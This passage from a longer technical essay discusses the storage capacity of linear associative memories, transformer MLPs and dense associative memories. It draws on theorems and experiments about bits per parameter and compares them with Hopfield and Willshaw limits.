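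*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that such a matrix can store *d*² facts, up to logarithmic factors. This is far more than the *d* facts that fit if all the keys are perpendicular, or than Hopfield's limit, which would be about 570 patterns for 4,096 units. The matrix can store more than a Hopfield network mainly because less has to be read out. A Hopfield network has to reproduce all 4,096 entries of a pattern, whereas the matrix's output only has to point more towards the right answer than towards any other on a fixed list. Choosing one of 100,000 answers takes 17 bits, compared with 4,096 for a whole dense pattern.

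In 2026 two teams worked out the exact limit. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for large random memories a suitable matrix exists if

*d*² > 2*N* ln *N*,

and that none exists below that value. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold by a method from statistical physics, for a version in which each question has its own list of wrong answers. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 628,000 facts.

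The plain Hebbian sum needs *d*² > 8*N* ln *N*, which allows only about 174,000 facts. The factor of four arises because interference in the Hebbian sum affects right and wrong answers alike, so recall starts to fail when the weakest right score falls to one half and the strongest wrong score rises to it. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best weights raise every right answer to just above the strongest wrong one. Recall then fails only when the strongest wrong score reaches 1, which takes twice the interference and therefore four times as many facts.

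At the exact limit, the matrix stores 628,000 facts of about 19 bits each in 16.8 million weights. That is 0.72 bits per weight, the same as the limit for sparse patterns. The two limits plausibly agree because a single answer chosen from a long list is itself an extremely sparse output. A matrix that links dense embeddings can thus store a very large number of items by keeping each one small, as a sparse network does.

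Networks of practical size do somewhat better than the formula. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the figure for 4,096 dimensions to about 860,000 facts, or roughly 1 bit per weight. They also consider an easier task, in which the right answer only has to rank near the top. If it may be anywhere in the top 1 per cent, their formula allows about 2 million facts, with a vanishing fraction of failures. Here too, the number of facts rises because each one carries less information. Each narrows down the answer by only a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, so the total is about 0.8 bits per weight.

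These theorems assume random vectors and a different answer for every question. Nichani and colleagues point out that if many questions share an answer, as when many cities are in France, the number of facts a single matrix can store may fall as low as *d*.

A wide enough MLP avoids this problem. Nichani and colleagues show that the number of facts an MLP with *m* neurons can store grows nearly in proportion to *m* × *d*, and so to the number of weights. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can store typed facts, such as the capital of France, in either its attention weights or its MLP. The model combines the subject and the relation into one key, so the weights can distinguish "capital" from "president" without a common offset for each relation.

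The proof leaves a large gap at practical sizes. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports that this MLP design falls short of the ideal number of facts per parameter by a factor of about (log *N*)^11, which is over a trillion for a million facts, ignoring constants. A newer design in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) stores *N* facts with a number of parameters proportional to *N* log *N*, the best possible rate, as long as the attention layer delivers the key with little enough noise. In tests, it needed at most three times as many parameters as an MLP trained in the usual way.

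### Bits per parameter in trained models

The theory predicts that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and experiments show the same, although the constant depends on what is measured. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. These details amount to about 48 bits per person. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one person for every 24 parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

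The count covers facts that a model can produce when asked in a different form, not word-for-word copies. Compressing each parameter to 8 bits left capacity unchanged, so the models used at least a quarter of the available bits. Compressing to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used its weights sparsely, with only 8.8 per cent of its parameters active for each token, but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size. Capacity for useful facts fell much further, by a factor of 20, when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, but marking the useful text with a special token limited the loss to a factor of 2.

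Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training small GPT-style models on random sequences. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the sequences. Storing parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures can exceed Gardner's limit of 2 because that limit applies to a single layer of threshold neurons. A model may store fewer bits of usable facts per parameter, since reciting a random sequence is easier than answering a question in new words.

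In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that two-layer transformers stored only 0.785 bits per parameter when they learned one random label for each short equation. This is close to 0.72, but probably by accident, since many equations had the same label and the models had several kinds of layer. More usefully, their fitted curve implies that filling a tenth of a model's capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, while filling half takes about 3,100. A model that has to learn quickly therefore needs much more capacity than the facts occupy.

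That helps explain why larger models memorise faster. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that large models can memorise a random binary sequence after seeing it once, and that models need fewer presentations to memorise new sequences after practising on others. One-shot learning, which Ison and colleagues' patients came close to, is therefore also possible in transformer weights, at least for simple material.

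*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that, over the range tested, the smallest width at which a transformer could memorise *N* items perfectly grew only as the logarithm of *N*, which seems to break the proportional rule. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the number of items would grow exponentially with width while the number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits, would grow only as the square of the width.

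*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual storage capacity for facts at 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses this range to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about a billion facts of 17 bits each if it stored nothing else. In practice, models store far fewer because many facts appear only a few times in the training data. The paper also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

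### Where exponential capacity comes from

Some newer networks seem to escape these limits. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield introduced one kind, the *dense associative memory*, in 2016. "Dense" here refers to the number of memories, not the fraction of active neurons. The network compares its current state with each stored pattern and raises the match to a high power before using it. With 1,000 neurons that are each +1 or −1, a stored pattern has an inner product of 1,000 with itself and about 32 with a random pattern. Raising both to the fourth power increases their ratio from about 32 to 1 to about a million to 1, so interference from other patterns almost disappears. Capacity then grows as a power of the number of neurons, or exponentially if the network uses an exponential function instead of a power.

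This extra capacity requires many more connections. Fourth powers correspond to connections among groups of four neurons, and 1,000 neurons have about 41 billion such groups, compared with half a million pairs. The number of patterns grows roughly as *N*³ and each contains *N* bits, so the total number of bits grows roughly as *N*⁴. The number of connections also grows as *N*⁴, so the bits per connection stay about the same.

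Krotov and Hopfield later replaced the group connections with ordinary ones to a layer of hidden neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) states that this version needs a separate hidden neuron for each memory. Each hidden neuron has a full set of weights that spells out its pattern, which amounts to 1 bit per weight for random patterns of +1s and −1s. The exponential figure is the number of patterns the visible neurons could distinguish. The hidden layer is a local code, which sparse and dense codes were meant to avoid. Attention in a transformer has a similar form and also keeps a separate key and value for every token in the text.

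These networks usually complete a pattern instead of moving to a different one. Burns (2024), in *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, built a version where a graph specifies which memories are associated. If the network both completes patterns and follows links, it can't recall a linked memory without partly recalling its neighbours. Burns therefore considers it unclear what "capacity" should mean for such a network, since the usual test requires recalling one pure pattern. The same problem would arise in a brain where seeing the Louvre always brings Paris partly to mind.

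Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues let several hidden neurons be active at once and let each one take part in many memories. With *H* hidden neurons, all 2^*H* combinations of activity can be stable states if there are many more visible neurons than hidden ones. Their simulations used 100 times as many. At that ratio, a network with 50 hidden and 5,000 visible neurons would have about 10^15 stable states with only 250,000 weights.

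But nobody can choose those 10^15 states independently, because each is a sum of some of the same 50 components. Choosing the components determines every state. This is Thorpe's compositional code again. Gritsenko and colleagues point out that, in general, stability doesn't show what a network has stored if patterns it never stored are also stable.

The network is more useful for memories that have parts in common. One with 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons learned 60,000 images of handwritten digits and settled into 57,913 different states for them. It has 39,200 weights, fewer than one per image, so it can't contain 60,000 independent pictures. The recalled digits were recognisable but not exact, and the cue supplied much of the information about which one to recall. A network for 50,000 more varied colour images had 500 hidden neurons and about 1.5 million weights. Similar images had overlapping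 hidden patterns, which would suit associations based on likeness but not an arbitrary link between a person and a landmark.

*Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) claims that a memory can store about 100 million arbitrary associations between sparse patterns in 5,000 dimensions, with 10 active units in each pattern. The arithmetic is correct for random patterns, but the memory has more than its 5,000 input units and 5,000 output units. A hidden layer between them has one unit for every pair of inputs, or about 12.5 million units. Each hidden unit can connect to any of the 5,000 outputs, so the memory needs about 62.5 billion on-or-off connections, or 7.8 gigabytes.

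As in Willshaw's memory, storing an association turns connections on, and the memory reaches its nominal limit when half of them are on. Each association takes 649 bits of storage, whatever the number of dimensions. Specifying 10 outputs out of 5,000 takes about 101 bits, so the memory holds about 0.16 bits per connection, less than a quarter of Willshaw's limit. The memory does have practical strengths. A version with 1,000 dimensions could still recall a pattern when three of its ten active units were missing, and up to its nominal limit the memory usually returns nothing when the cue is unfamiliar.

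Willshaw's older design would do about as well with the same number of connections. Two layers of 250,000 units each, joined by 62.5 billion on-or-off synapses, could store about 108 million pairs of patterns, with 20 active units in each pattern. About one recall in four would include a wrong unit.
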